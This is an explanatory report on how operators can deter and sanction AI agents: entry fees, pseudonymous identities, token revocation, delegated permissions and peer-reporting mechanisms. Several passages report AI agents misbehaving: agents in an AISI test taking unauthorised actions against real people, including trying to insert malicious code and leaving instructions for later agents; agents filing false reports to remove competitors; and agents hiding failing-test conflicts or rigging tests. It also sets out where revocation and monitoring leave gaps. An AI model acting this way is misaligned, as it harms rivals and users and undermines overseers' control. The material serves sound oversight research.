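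Players could still prevent cheating by agreeing that a single violation would end cooperation for everyone, but this is as fragile as contagion. Friedman and Resnick prove that, with a small share of malicious players or mistakes, no equilibrium achieves substantially more cooperation than one in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting bad treatment from established players for a while. Honest newcomers are also treated this way because nobody can tell them apart from the cheats among them.

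An entry fee is another way to make a new name expensive. In the running example (v = 10, w = 2, δ = 0.9 and q = 0.25), permanent exclusion is enough to deter a violation that gains the agent g = 15. But suppose a banned agent can return at once under a new name for a fee F. The ban then costs it only F, paid one period later, and the agent complies if

g ≤ qδF.

An entry fee of 5 deters only violations that gain an agent up to about 1.1. Deterring a violation that gains 15 requires a fee of about 67. An honest newcomer gains 8 per period from access, worth 80 in total, so it would pay at most 80 to enter. If the fee is higher than that, a banned agent would rather stay out, and the threat of a ban is again as strong as permanent exclusion.

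A fee between 67 and 80 therefore works in this example, but false positives can eliminate that range. If the institution wrongly bans a compliant agent with probability 0.02 per period, honest agents can expect to pay the fee more than once. A newcomer would then pay at most about 68, while deterring a violation that gains an agent 15 would require a fee of about 72, so no fee would both deter the violation and be acceptable to newcomers.

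### Who can afford to enter?

A fee of 67 keeps out honest agents that would gain less than that from access. An agent that would earn 8 per period instead of 10 would gain only 60 in total, so it stays away. So does an agent that would earn 10 but needs access for only ten periods, which is worth about 52. Friedman and Resnick count this as a real loss, because such a system can admit one more player at practically no cost. The fee also favours larger operators, since a company that enters under one name can spread it over a thousand agents, while a hobbyist pays the same amount for one.

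A refundable deposit is less wasteful, because an honest deployer gets it back when it leaves. But deterring a gain of 15 still takes a deposit of 60, which the deployer must have up front. Some agent marketplaces use escrow, a deposit for a single deal. Mao and colleagues describe a protocol on the platform Virtuals that holds the payment and the goods until an evaluator agent has checked whether the seller kept to the agreement. This protects traders who know nothing about each other, unless someone compromises the evaluator.

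With probation, newcomers give up earnings instead of paying a fee. Suppose a newcomer gets only small jobs and earns 2 per period, no more than it would outside. To deter a gain of 15, probation has to last about 17 periods, and the newcomer in the example loses as much as it would by paying a fee of 67. However, joining is now worthwhile for the agent that would earn 8 inside, because it gives up less in each period of probation. Probation is also more wasteful than a fee, because the lost trade benefits nobody, while a fee goes to the operator. An agent with one short task would never complete its probation, so it makes more sense for the deployer to complete probation once for all its agents.

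If the operator can recognise a returning deployer, it can exclude that deployer from the environment permanently and trust newcomers from the first day. Deployers must then verify their identities, which is easy for an established company but may be difficult for a person without the right documents. The owner of a banned company can still register another, so the operator has to check who controls an applicant. Deployers can also lend their identities, although Chan and colleagues think many would hesitate because the borrower could ruin the lender's reputation.

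It seems best to let deployers choose between getting verified, which gives them free entry, and accepting a deposit or probation. *IDs for AI Systems* recommends something similar for services that handle financial transactions. These services could limit the number of requests from agents without an ID, but should still let them in.

### Does accountability require a name?

Some people, such as whistleblowers or patients looking for information about an illness, have good reasons to hide that an agent is working for them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al.) warns that reduced anonymity can endanger people's safety and discourage them from reporting wrongdoing or expressing new ideas. Verifying users' identities also creates a database that thieves can steal and governments can demand.

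The identity provider is itself a privacy risk. In the system that South and colleagues propose, the provider takes part in every login, so it can see which services a person's agents visit and build a detailed profile. Like Kühlewind and Birkholz, they suggest using a different pseudonym at each service, but they note that this adds complexity. They also discuss a signed credential that the agent carries, which lets it disclose only the facts a service needs, without relying on a single provider.

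An operator doesn't need to know a banned deployer's name just to keep it out. The computer scientists Ford and Strauss argue that accountability usually fails online because identities are disposable, not because they are anonymous. A banned user can open another account. Moore (2018), writing about public debate, likewise says that a durable identity doesn't have to be a real name, as long as it stays the same within a particular context.

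Friedman and Resnick propose such an identity, which they call a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. A certificate provider gives each person exactly one identifier per community, unrelated to the person's real name, and standard encryption techniques are enough to build the system. A banned person can't get a second identifier for that community, but can still start with a clean record in others. If several support groups count as one community, a ban from one can apply in all of them. Ford and Strauss propose handing out pseudonyms at events that people attend in person, so that nobody gets two.

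These schemes work better for people than for companies, because a person can attend only one event at a time, while a company can have any number of subsidiaries. They also make mistakes more serious, because someone the operator wrongly bans for life can't start again under another name. Bans tied to permanent identifiers should therefore require stronger evidence or expire.

A victim who wants compensation beyond the deposit has to know whom to sue, so a pseudonym is not enough. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the deployer's real identity and reveal it only when needed, much as Internet providers can identify a customer in a criminal investigation. The paper does not specify who could request the name or under what conditions. For small transactions, a deposit and a durable pseudonym should usually be enough. The case for a verified name behind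 the pseudonym is much stronger when an agent can cause losses far larger than any deposit.

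## How is an agent's access withdrawn, and how quickly?

An operator's decision to exclude an agent takes effect only when the programs that control access to the operator's services start refusing the agent's requests. Some of these programs may keep accepting the requests for minutes or hours after the decision.

Suppose the shop's purchasing agent places an order. It sends the request with a credential, usually an access token, a string that represents a permission. An enforcement point, such as a gateway in front of the ordering service, checks that the token is genuine and has not expired. It then consults the access policy, the rules on what each agent may do and under which conditions. The policy might let this agent place orders of up to 500 credits until Friday. The gateway forwards an order that fits the policy and refuses any other.

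A valid token doesn't guarantee that the deployer permitted the action. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, gives the example of a user who lets an agent send a summary to Alice. If the system that issues the credential turns this into a general permission to send mail, the mail service will also deliver the summary to Bob. The service checks the credential correctly, but the credential doesn't limit the recipients.

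An operator revokes a token by cancelling it at the authorisation server, the program that issued it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes how this works in OAuth, a widely used standard for giving programs limited access to a service. The server has to invalidate the token immediately, but the change may take time to reach other servers. The procedure is meant for programs that give up their own tokens, for example after a user logs out. A cheating agent won't do that, but the standard also allows the server to cancel tokens without such a request to counter a threat.

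### How services find out

A self-contained access token holds signed information that a service can check without contacting the authorisation server. This is fast and works even when that server is down, but the service keeps accepting a revoked token until it expires. If the operator revokes a one-hour token just after issuing it, an agent that makes one call a second can make 3,600 more calls, compared with 300 on a five-minute token. With five-minute tokens, though, the agent has to exchange a longer-lived credential, called a refresh token, for a new access token twelve times an hour instead of once. Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that revoking the refresh token doesn't immediately end access tokens that the server has already issued, unless the server can revoke those too.

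A revocation list is a published list of cancelled credentials. Services download it at intervals and check each credential they receive against it. If a service downloads the list every ten minutes, an agent that makes one call per second can make up to 600 more calls after its credential is cancelled. More frequent downloads shorten this delay but increase traffic, and every service has to store the list. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) also points out that such lists cancel a whole credential rather than one particular delegation from one agent to another.

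A service can also ask the authorisation server on every call whether the agent's token is still active, using the exchange defined in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015). A revoked agent then gets almost no further calls through. However, every call waits for an extra network trip, and a thousand agents each making one call a second cause 3.6 million checks an hour. Services can reduce the load by reusing a reply for a while, but Richer notes that a revoked token still works during that time. If services reuse replies for one minute, an agent calling at that rate can make up to 60 more calls. If the authorisation server stops responding, services must either refuse all agents or accept them unchecked.

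Finally, the authorisation server can notify services when it revokes access. In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation (2025), a standards body, approved the Shared Signals Framework for sending such notices between companies. According to the foundation, services that relied on another organisation's login previously had no way to receive security updates after the initial login, although sessions often last days or weeks. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines the notices, including one for revoked sessions, and explicitly covers "human or robotic users". The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) lists the minimum features that software needs to exchange them. The notices cause little traffic, but they reach only services that have agreed to receive them.

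The table compares these methods for an agent that makes one call a second to a single service.

| Method | Most calls after revocation | Traffic | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour token, checked locally | 3,600 | 1 renewal an hour | Leaves an offender active for a long time |
| Five-minute token, checked locally | 300 | 12 renewals an hour | Honest agents stop if they can't renew |
| Revocation list, downloaded every ten minutes | 600 | 6 downloads an hour | Every service must store and update the list |
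| Central check on every call | Almost none | 3,600 checks an hour | Slows every call |
| Central check, reused for one minute | 60 | About 60 checks an hour | Leaves a short gap |
| Shared signals | Few, if the signal arrives | 1 message per revocation | A lost signal leaves the token working until it expires |

It makes sense to combine short-lived tokens, shared signals and central checks. A shared signal normally stops the agent within moments. If the signal gets lost, a five-minute token limits the agent to at most 300 more calls. The operator can keep central checks for actions that are hard to undo.

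An agent that makes 100 calls a second could still make 30,000 calls in five minutes. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) therefore suggests limiting the number of operations a credential allows, as well as its lifetime. An agent with a credential for 50 calls can make at most 50 calls, however long revocation takes. If the agent uses several services, they need a shared counter, which brings back some of the traffic of a central check.

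### When a revocation takes effect

An operator may receive confirmation that its revocation signal arrived while the agent carries on working. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide a revocation into six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. It queues a message.
3. A receiver acknowledges the message.
4. The receiver stores it.
5. Every gateway starts refusing the credential.
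6. No forbidden action takes effect during a set period afterwards.

In the researchers' main experiment, Keycloak, an open-source identity server, sent revocation signals to two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. The researchers blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways, but that receiver still acknowledged and stored the signal, so Keycloak had no sign of a problem. The researchers then made 225 calls with the revoked permission, and 112 went through and created files or database entries. No calls went through when the connection worked. The results were the same in all 30 repetitions on each of two separately built systems.

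The result shows that an operator can't rule out such failures from delivery reports. It doesn't indicate how often they happen in practice, because the researchers had assigned exactly 112 calls to the four gateways they cut off. In another test, an agent running GPT-4.1 mini worked on ten tasks and chose its own calls. When the revocation reached the gateways, they refused all 31 of the agent's later calls. When the revocation reached only the receivers, 344 calls went through, and 145 of them changed files or databases.

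Liu and colleagues count a revocation as complete only if every gateway has confirmed it and separate evidence shows that no forbidden action took effect. An operator could also test a revocation by presenting the cancelled credential at each gateway. The notices that Cappalli and Tulshibagwale define can include the time of the revocation, so a service that receives one late can still look for damage by searching its logs for requests it accepted after that time.

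### What delay does to deterrence

The operator has to notice a violation and decide what to do before it can revoke an agent's access, and this may take much longer than the revocation itself. The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gives a timeline for a real case. In July 2026, AISI gave agents a cybersecurity challenge and open access to the internet. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project.

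On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. The unauthorised activity had begun on July 25, about three days before it was detected. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test live and is now introducing it.

AISI could also contain the agents quickly because it was running them itself. A marketplace operator can close its own services to an agent, but it can't switch off the deployer's machine.

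Delay allows more damage and also weakens the threat of exclusion. In the running example, permanent exclusion from the next period deters violations that gain the agent up to 18. If exclusion starts five periods later, that limit falls to 18 × 0.9⁵, or about 10.6, so a violation that gains the agent 15 becomes profitable.

This assumes that the agent cheats only once. An agent that knows it is about to lose its access anyway has little reason to behave. If a caught agent cheats in each of its five remaining periods, it complies from the start only if

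g × (1 + q(δ + δ² + … + δ⁵)) ≤ 10.6,

which lowers the bound to about 5.5. An operator should therefore suspend an agent before telling it that it faces exclusion.

The effect of a token's lifetime on deterrence depends on how long a period is. If a period is a day, a one-hour token makes almost no difference to the bound. In that case, the better reason to shorten the token's lifetime is to limit the damage an agent could do with 3,600 more calls.

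### Permissions that agents pass on

Agents often delegate parts of a job. The shop's agent might use one agent to compare prices and another, run by a delivery company, to arrange transport. Both need some of the shop's permissions. Under *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for keeping agents' keys in secure hardware, each agent in the chain can pass on only permissions it already has, and they can't last longer than its own.

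Agents that each stay within their permissions can together exceed what the user authorized. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that is allowed to buy one item and delegates the purchase to two others, each also allowed to buy one. Both buy it, and the user ends up with two. To prevent this, the agents need a shared record in which one of them reserves the purchase before making it.

Revoking a parent agent's token may leave its sub-agents active because they have their own credentials. A service that checks these credentials locally can accept them without checking the parent's token. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* calls revocation "largely unsolved" for tokens that agents can pass on without contacting the issuer, since there is no clear way to send the revocation to agents further down the chain.

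Work can also continue after the agent that started it has been stopped. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a controller that successfully cancels a task, revokes the agent's token and sees its process exit. But the agent had already reserved something from a provider and queued a message, so a remote worker can still pick up the message and complete the transaction. The paper proposes that the provider check the permission again at the moment it would carry out the action. In the paper's tests, the late action went through in three simulated runs without this check and was blocked in two runs with it.

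A service could check the whole chain of permissions on every call, but *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) notes that this takes longer as the chain gets deeper. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes another option, heartbeat-bound credentials, which lapse unless a sub-agent's parent regularly proves that it is still active. This limits how long a sub-agent can keep working after its parent stops. If credentials lapse after a minute without proof, a sub-agent that makes one call a second can make at most about 60 more calls. However, a brief network failure at the parent could also stop honest sub-agents.

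Cutting off every agent below the parent can remove too much access. If a scheduling agent and a billing agent have both authorised the same specialist and the scheduling agent withdraws its permission, the specialist should still be able to work for the billing agent. A revocation that covers only one company's agents can also miss some. If the specialist has delegated work to an agent at another company, that agent will stay active.

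*VERA* proposes that when a permission is withdrawn, an agent should lose access only if every chain of permissions leading to the agent includes that permission. The paper tested this rule on 25 combinations of workflows and inputs in LangGraph, a framework for building multi-agent systems. Agents had more than one parent in 13 of the combinations and were shared between deployers in 8. These were selected test cases, so they don't show how common sharing is in practice.

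This rule suits a deployer who is ending one working relationship. It would be too lenient as a penalty, because an agent that broke the rules would keep its access as long as somebody else had authorised it. The operator should withdraw all of that agent's permissions at once. *VERA* shows that if software evaluates each withdrawal separately, it may count another of the agent's permissions as valid every time, and so never remove the agent.

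### Sanctions short of exclusion

Permanent exclusion is too harsh for most violations. Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues argue in *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems* (2016) that a norm shouldn't have a single fixed penalty, and that whoever imposes the sanction should consider the circumstances. In their example, three neighbours sell solar power together, and one fails to deliver because she neglected to service her panels. The other two may take into account that she has been reliable in the past. Nardin and colleagues also count reactions to compliance as sanctions, so a sanction can be a reward, such as a better reputation.

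An operator of an agent environment could use this ladder:

| Sanction | What happens | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The violation goes on the agent's record | A first, minor violation or an unclear norm |
| Rate limit | The agent can make fewer calls | Flooding a service, or suspicious activity under review |
| Narrower permissions | The agent loses the tool or data it misused | Misuse of one function |
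| Suspension | The agent loses all access for a time | A serious violation, or a case awaiting a decision |
| Exclusion | The agent loses access for good | Repeated or deliberate serious violations |
| Loss borne by the deployer | The deployer forfeits a deposit or pays a fine | A violation that loss of access wouldn't deter |

Milder sanctions deter less. In the running example, a rate limit that cuts the agent's earnings from 10 to 6 for ten periods deters only offences that would gain the agent less than about 5.9. A warning doesn't reduce the agent's earnings, so it deters only if a repeat offence brings a heavier penalty.

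Suspension can deter almost as much as permanent exclusion. Nardin and colleagues mention a penalty that bars an energy broker from signing new contracts for up to 30 days. In the running example, losing all access for 30 periods deters gains of up to 17.2, compared with 18 for permanent exclusion, because the agent gives little weight to losses that distant. For a more patient deployer with δ = 0.99, the limits are about 51 for suspension and 198 for permanent exclusion, so permanence matters much more. Since suspension is also easier to correct after a mistake, it seems a better default for agents with short horizons, unless they are too dangerous to let back in.

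The penalty on the broker applies only to new contracts, so its existing customers don't suffer for its violation. An operator could similarly let a suspended agent finish deals it has already made, provided those deals aren't part of the problem. Nardin and colleagues also describe an energy provider that a broker can't abandon because no other provider in the region can supply enough power. If many agents depend on an offender in this way, the operator may prefer to fine the offender's deployer.

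Enforcement points can apply most of these sanctions the same way they apply a revocation. The profile by Cappalli and Tulshibagwale includes a notice that the permissions in a token have changed, so an operator can reduce an agent's role without ending its session. Notices can also include a reason for the user, but under Richer's standard, a server answering a central check should not disclose why a token is inactive. The operator should therefore explain a sanction to the deployer separately, so that the deployer can correct the problem.

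### What revocation cannot do

Revocation can't undo an action that has already taken effect. A refund may compensate for an unauthorised purchase, but nothing can reverse the disclosure of a secret. Zhou and Zhang add that revoking an agent's credential doesn't cancel requests it has already submitted. If a request times out just before the revocation, the operator can block a second attempt but has to check with the service that received the request to find out whether the first one succeeded.

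Revocation also can't recover copied data. If an agent has downloaded a customer list, the operator can stop it from reading the list again, but the copy stays on the deployer's machine. The agent can also leave material for other agents to use. In AISI's test, one agent posted public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub, offering to collaborate and giving instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used them. Shutting down the agents didn't remove this material, so AISI had to work with GitHub to remove it.

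A revocation also has no effect at a service that never receives it. Liu and colleagues note that no protocol can deliver a revocation to a gateway while the gateway is unreachable. The operator can program its gateways to refuse all requests if they lose contact, but then every network failure locks out honest agents. The operator has no such control over a rival marketplace, which may ignore the revocation even if it receives the notice.

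Researchers have built systems that handle parts of revocation, such as cancelling tokens that depend on a revoked permission. Zhou and Zhang consider it an open question what revocation can guarantee when a job involves several services, because only some services can cancel requests or report their outcome. They also want tests to look for unauthorised actions that an agent could still take, even if it took none during the test. Otherwise, a failed revocation could look successful because the agent happened not to use the permission.

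## What happens when agents report one another?

Reading every message costs the operator money, and an operator that reads only a sample misses violations. Other agents have often seen the misconduct while doing their own work. A seller sees its competitors' advertisements, and a member of a price-fixing group knows about the agreement even if the operator can't read the channel the group used. If agents report what they see, the monitoring program only has to examine the reported conduct.

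The whistleblowers in the DeepMind run sent reports that nobody acted on. If an operator does act on reports, agents can use them to harm rivals. When agents compete for the same customers, each gains if a rival loses its access, whether or not the rival broke a rule.

### A test with honest and dishonest reporters

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated three environments in which agents could report one another:

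- In the social media environment, each agent advertised a product, and 64 simulated users voted for the posts they liked best. The norms came from Meta's advertising rules and banned deceptive claims, among other things.
- In the chatbot environment, pairs of agents answered the same request, and five simulated users chose the better answer. The norms came from OpenAI's usage policies.
- In the fishery, agents caught fish from a shared lake that would collapse if they took too many. The norms came from a United Nations code for responsible fishing.

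The first two environments had 16 to 64 agents, and the fishery had 4 to 20. Half the agents were good and half were bad. Each simulation lasted up to 15 rounds, and the researchers repeated every setting with 8 random seeds. In each round, an agent could report any number of others, giving a reason each time. The only penalty was removal, after which an agent earned nothing. Agents could see who had been removed, but not who had reported them.

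Some of the bad agents represented models that become harmful by accident. Earlier research had found that a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples may also misbehave in unrelated tasks. Ye and Steinhardt therefore fine-tuned a Qwen model on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code. They trained the good agents on good advice and secure code, so that any difference in behavior would come from the content of the training.

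Other bad agents represented deployers who want to win by any means. One prompt told the agent to maximise its reward and ignore ethics, but didn't mention reporting. Another hinted that the agent could use the enforcement system to remove competitors. The most explicit prompt told it to use the report tool to remove them. With three environments and four kinds of bad agent, there were 12 settings.

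After each run, a language model judged which agents had violated a norm. A report counted as false if this judge had not flagged its target. The judge agreed with a stronger model on 81–89% of agents, but missed between a fifth and a quarter of the violators. Some "false" reports were therefore probably justified, including some from good agents.

### How false reports wrecked the simplest mechanism

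The simplest mechanism, called Naive, removes every agent that anyone reports. In the social media and chatbot environments, the fine-tuned bad agents filed a much larger share of false reports than the good agents did. As a result, Naive removed compliant agents almost as fast as violators.

The fine-tuning data was unrelated to reporting, and the agents were instructed to follow the norms. Some agents still wrote in their reasoning that they were reporting another agent because its product competed with theirs, and one added that "it's always good to eliminate competition". Only bad agents reasoned this way. They also occasionally asked other agents to report a competitor, or threatened to report a competitor themselves. Ye and Steinhardt found the same main pattern with another model, GPT-OSS-120B.

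In the fishery, the same fine-tuned agents filed mostly accurate reports, which Ye and Steinhardt attribute to self-interest. A chatbot gains from the removal of any rival, so it has no reason to single out rivals that break the rules. But overfishing reduces every agent's future catch. When the lake is half full, it regrows by 225 fish per round, or about 11 for each of 20 agents, while a single agent can take up to 100. A selfish agent should therefore report the agents that take the most, and these are usually the violators.

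This protection disappeared when the bad agents' prompts told them to win at all costs. In the fishery, even those given no hint about reporting filed false reports far more often than the fine-tuned agents. Naive then removed most of the population within three rounds. In the other two environments, the same prompt increased false reports only modestly, and agents matched the fine-tuned agents' rate only when their prompt hinted at abuse. An operator can't assume that a common interest will keep reports honest if some deployers have told their agents to beat everyone else.

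In early chatbot trials, agents rarely thought about reporting, so Ye and Steinhardt added a reminder for agents to consider how to improve their leaderboard position and whether their last opponent had broken a norm. Every agent received the reminder, so it doesn't explain why bad agents lied more often than good ones. But mentioning both ideas together may have encouraged some agents to see reporting as a way to improve their position.

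### Checking reports and punishing false ones

An obvious improvement is to check a report before acting on it. The Checked mechanism does this with a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, which reads the accused agent's last three rounds of actions and the reporter's reason. The system removes the accused only if the model finds a clear violation. The model uses little enough compute to run on many reports.

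Checked has two weaknesses. Every report requires a check, and an agent isn't penalized for a false report, so it can file another in the next round. If the checker wrongly confirms 10% of false reports and its mistakes are independent, an agent that reports an innocent rival five times has a 41% chance of getting it removed.

Another mechanism, Backfire, removes the reporter if the checker rejects its report. This stops repeated attempts, but punishes one honest mistake as harshly as repeated lying. It also punishes honest agents for the checker's mistakes. If the checker wrongly rejects 10% of accurate reports, an agent that files ten of them has a 65% chance of losing its access, so deployers would have reason to tell their agents not to report anything.

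### Giving each reporter a reputation

Ye and Steinhardt designed two further mechanisms that judge reporters by their record. In RepVote, an agent's reputation is

ρ = (α + v)/(α + β + v + f),

where v is the number of its reports that the checker has confirmed and f is the number it has rejected. The constants α = 2 and β = 1 give a newcomer the same reputation as an agent with two confirmed reports and one rejected report, about 0.67.

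When an agent files a report, RepVote adds the agent's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused. The system checks the accused only when this score reaches 0.67. One report from a newcomer is enough, but an agent that often files false reports needs to report repeatedly or have other agents report too. After the check, the suspicion score returns to zero, and the reputation of every agent that contributed to the score goes up or down.

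RepVote counts confirmed and rejected reports equally, so an agent can offset its lies with accurate reports about obvious violations. Ye and Steinhardt call this reputation laundering. A fixed heavier penalty makes laundering more expensive by replacing f with kf, where k = 3 in the main experiments. EscRepVote goes further and makes each false report more costly than the last. The first costs k, the second 2k, the third 3k and so on, so the formula becomes

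ρ = (α + v)/(α + β + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)).

Consider a reporter with two confirmed and two rejected reports.

| Rule | Penalty for two false reports | Calculation | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (RepVote) | 2 | 4/7 | 0.57 |
| Fixed heavier penalty | 3 + 3 = 6 | 4/11 | 0.36 |
| Escalating penalty (EscRepVote) | 3 + 6 = 9 | 4/14 | 0.29 |

Under all three rules, a single report from this agent is no longer enough to trigger a check. EscRepVote requires three such reports.

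The difference grows with the number of reports. If half of an agent's reports are false, its reputation approaches 0.5 under equal weights, 0.25 under the fixed penalty and zero under the escalating one. An agent that files 300 reports can include 100 false ones under equal weights, 42 under the fixed penalty and 9 under the escalating one without its reputation ever dropping below a newcomer's, according to Ye and Steinhardt's formulas.

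This severity also affects honest agents whose reports are rejected. Under EscRepVote, one rejected report cuts a newcomer's reputation from 0.67 to 0.33, and the agent needs six confirmed reports to recover. After two rejections, it needs 18. A false report under EscRepVote only reduces the reporter's influence over what happens to others, whereas under Backfire it leads directly to the reporter's removal.

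These mechanisms also depend on agents keeping the same identity. An agent with a reputation of 0.29 could more than double it by returning under a new name. The experiments had no newcomers, so they didn't test this. In an open environment, the operator would have to attach reputations to deployers or give newcomers a much lower starting value. A lower starting value would make newcomers' accurate first reports less useful.

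### Which mechanism removed the right agents?

To compare the mechanisms, Ye and Steinhardt tracked the share of violators and the share of compliant agents that each mechanism had removed by each round. They plotted the first share against the second and measured the area under the curve (AUC). Normalized AUC is this area divided by the area that random removal would have produced over the same range, so a score of 1 is no better than chance. If a mechanism removes violators at twice the rate of compliant agents throughout a run and ends with 40% of violators and 20% of compliant agents removed, its normalized AUC is 2.

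The table gives the average score in each setting.

| Setting | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media, fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Social media, told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Social media, hint of abuse | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Social media, told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
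| Chatbot, fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Chatbot, told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbot, hint of abuse | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbot, told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery, fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishery, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishery, hint of abuse | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
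| Fishery, told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, and its lowest score was 1.77. Backfire came first in five settings, all with prompts that hinted at abuse or demanded it. Agents that file many false reports give Backfire many chances to remove them. But Backfire had the worst score in the table, 0.72 with fine-tuned chatbot agents, where it did worse than random removal. An operator that doesn't know what kind of bad agents to expect has good reason to prefer EscRepVote.

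According to the paper's text, Checked beat Naive in all 12 settings, but at two decimal places they tie at 0.92 in the last one, where both did slightly worse than chance.

Reputation also saved some of the tokens spent on checks. EscRepVote used fewer than Checked in 8 settings, and its use ranged from 63% to 171% of Checked's across settings. The highest figure came from the social media agents told to abuse reports, so an operator can't count on savings during an attack.

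Small differences in the table probably mean little, and the broad pattern across settings is more convincing than the ranking in any one of them. Ye and Steinhardt reran EscRepVote with four seeds in nine of the settings while testing other values of k. With k still at 3, its score in the first setting was 3.40 instead of 2.76. The score for chatbot agents told to win went from 4.43 to 3.13, 6.61 and 3.64 as k rose from 1 to 7, which the researchers attributed to random variation.

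Normalized AUC also doesn't measure how many violators a mechanism removes. A mechanism that removes 10% of violators and 5% of compliant agents can score 2, the same as one that removes 40% and 20%. This matters for EscRepVote, which removed violators more slowly than some alternatives in several settings. In the compliance condition, slower removal means weaker deterrence. The scores measure only whether the mechanisms removed the right agents, not deterrence.

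Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that their environments are abstractions and that real agents don't divide neatly into good and bad. Two of the prompts told bad agents to make their reports look reasonable, but the experiments did not cover more sophisticated attacks on the checker, such as posts written to manipulate it. The formulas for laundering assume that an agent lies at a steady rate, and they don't cover agents that adapt to their current reputation or coordinate with others. The experiments varied only how the system weighs reports. Reporting was always voluntary, and removal was the only penalty. Suspensions or reduced visibility would make false reports less damaging but also weaken the threat to violators.

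### Will agents report at all?

Reputation makes reports more reliable, but gives agents no reason to file them. Agents may stay silent even about problems in their own work. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) describes earlier research in which agents had coding tasks where one of the tests contradicted the instructions, so no program could follow the instructions and pass every test. The agents often recognised the conflict but did not tell the user.

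Ozer and colleagues gave such tasks to teams of three agents and a scripted fourth member. The other agents cheated in 55.7% of cases when the fourth member announced in the team chat that it had left the faulty test failing and explained this in its report, compared with 62.9% when it said nothing. Open reporting may therefore encourage some honesty in others, although most agents still cheated.

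Training can make agents less likely to report problems. *Avalon-M1* (2026) followed agents at successive stages of training on collective rewards. At every stage, at least 99% of the agents playing engineers refused to sign a doctored safety report. But agents reported problems to humans less often as training went on, and the decline lasted in scenarios about a cyberattack and a takeover. The paper suggests this happened because the agents had no reward or mechanism for reporting externally, but its experiments don't isolate the cause. When an agent refuses to take part in misconduct but doesn't report it, the operator still doesn't know what the other agents are doing.

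### Paying monitors from access fees

An operator could pay agents to find violations and fund the payments from fines, but an agent that owes a fine may leave and return under another name. *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2018) proposes charging agents for access instead. Its example is a website where agents post content and some posts violate a norm, such as a ban on copyrighted images.

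An agent pays one token to submit a post. Agents that want to earn tokens volunteer to check it, and the system chooses one of them at random as the monitor. The monitor gets nothing if the post is acceptable. If it finds a violation, the system discards the post and the monitor receives 1/b tokens, where b is the share of posts that violate the norm. With b = 0.2, a monitor finds a violation in one check out of five and receives five tokens for it, so it earns an average of one token per check, the same as the price of a post.

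The submitting agent gives its token to a randomly chosen agent, and another randomly chosen agent that has enough tokens pays the monitor. This keeps the total number of tokens constant. If agents had too many, nobody would need to monitor, and if they had too few, many couldn't post.

Alechina and colleagues first assume that violations are accidental. They prove that a large system of patient agents has an approximate equilibrium in which each agent volunteers to monitor whenever its tokens fall below a certain number, and could gain only a negligible amount by doing something else. In this equilibrium somebody checks every post, so no violation gets through. In another equilibrium, nobody monitors and everyone posts freely. They suggest that the operator publish the strategy it wants agents to follow, because no agent gains by departing from it once enough others have adopted it.

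Perfect enforcement is impossible when agents violate the norm on purpose. If monitors caught every violation, agents would stop committing them. Monitors would then earn nothing and stop checking, and agents would benefit from violations again.

The operator can still keep violations rare. Suppose an acceptable post is worth 1 to its author and a bad one is worth κ = 4 if it gets through. If monitors check a random 75% of posts (1 − 1/κ), a bad post has a one-in-four chance of getting through, so it is worth 1 on average, the same as an acceptable post.

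The operator also chooses a tolerable rate of bad posts, say 2%, and pays monitors 50 tokens for each one they find, so that they again earn one token per check on average. If the actual rate rises to 4%, the operator raises the share of posts checked to 87.5%. The average value of a bad post then falls to 0.5, and agents submit fewer of them. If the rate drops to 1%, the operator has only half of the posts checked, and bad posts become profitable again. The system needs some bad posts to keep monitors motivated, since they are paid for finding them. With 2% bad posts and 75% of posts checked, about 0.5% of all posts would be bad and go undetected.

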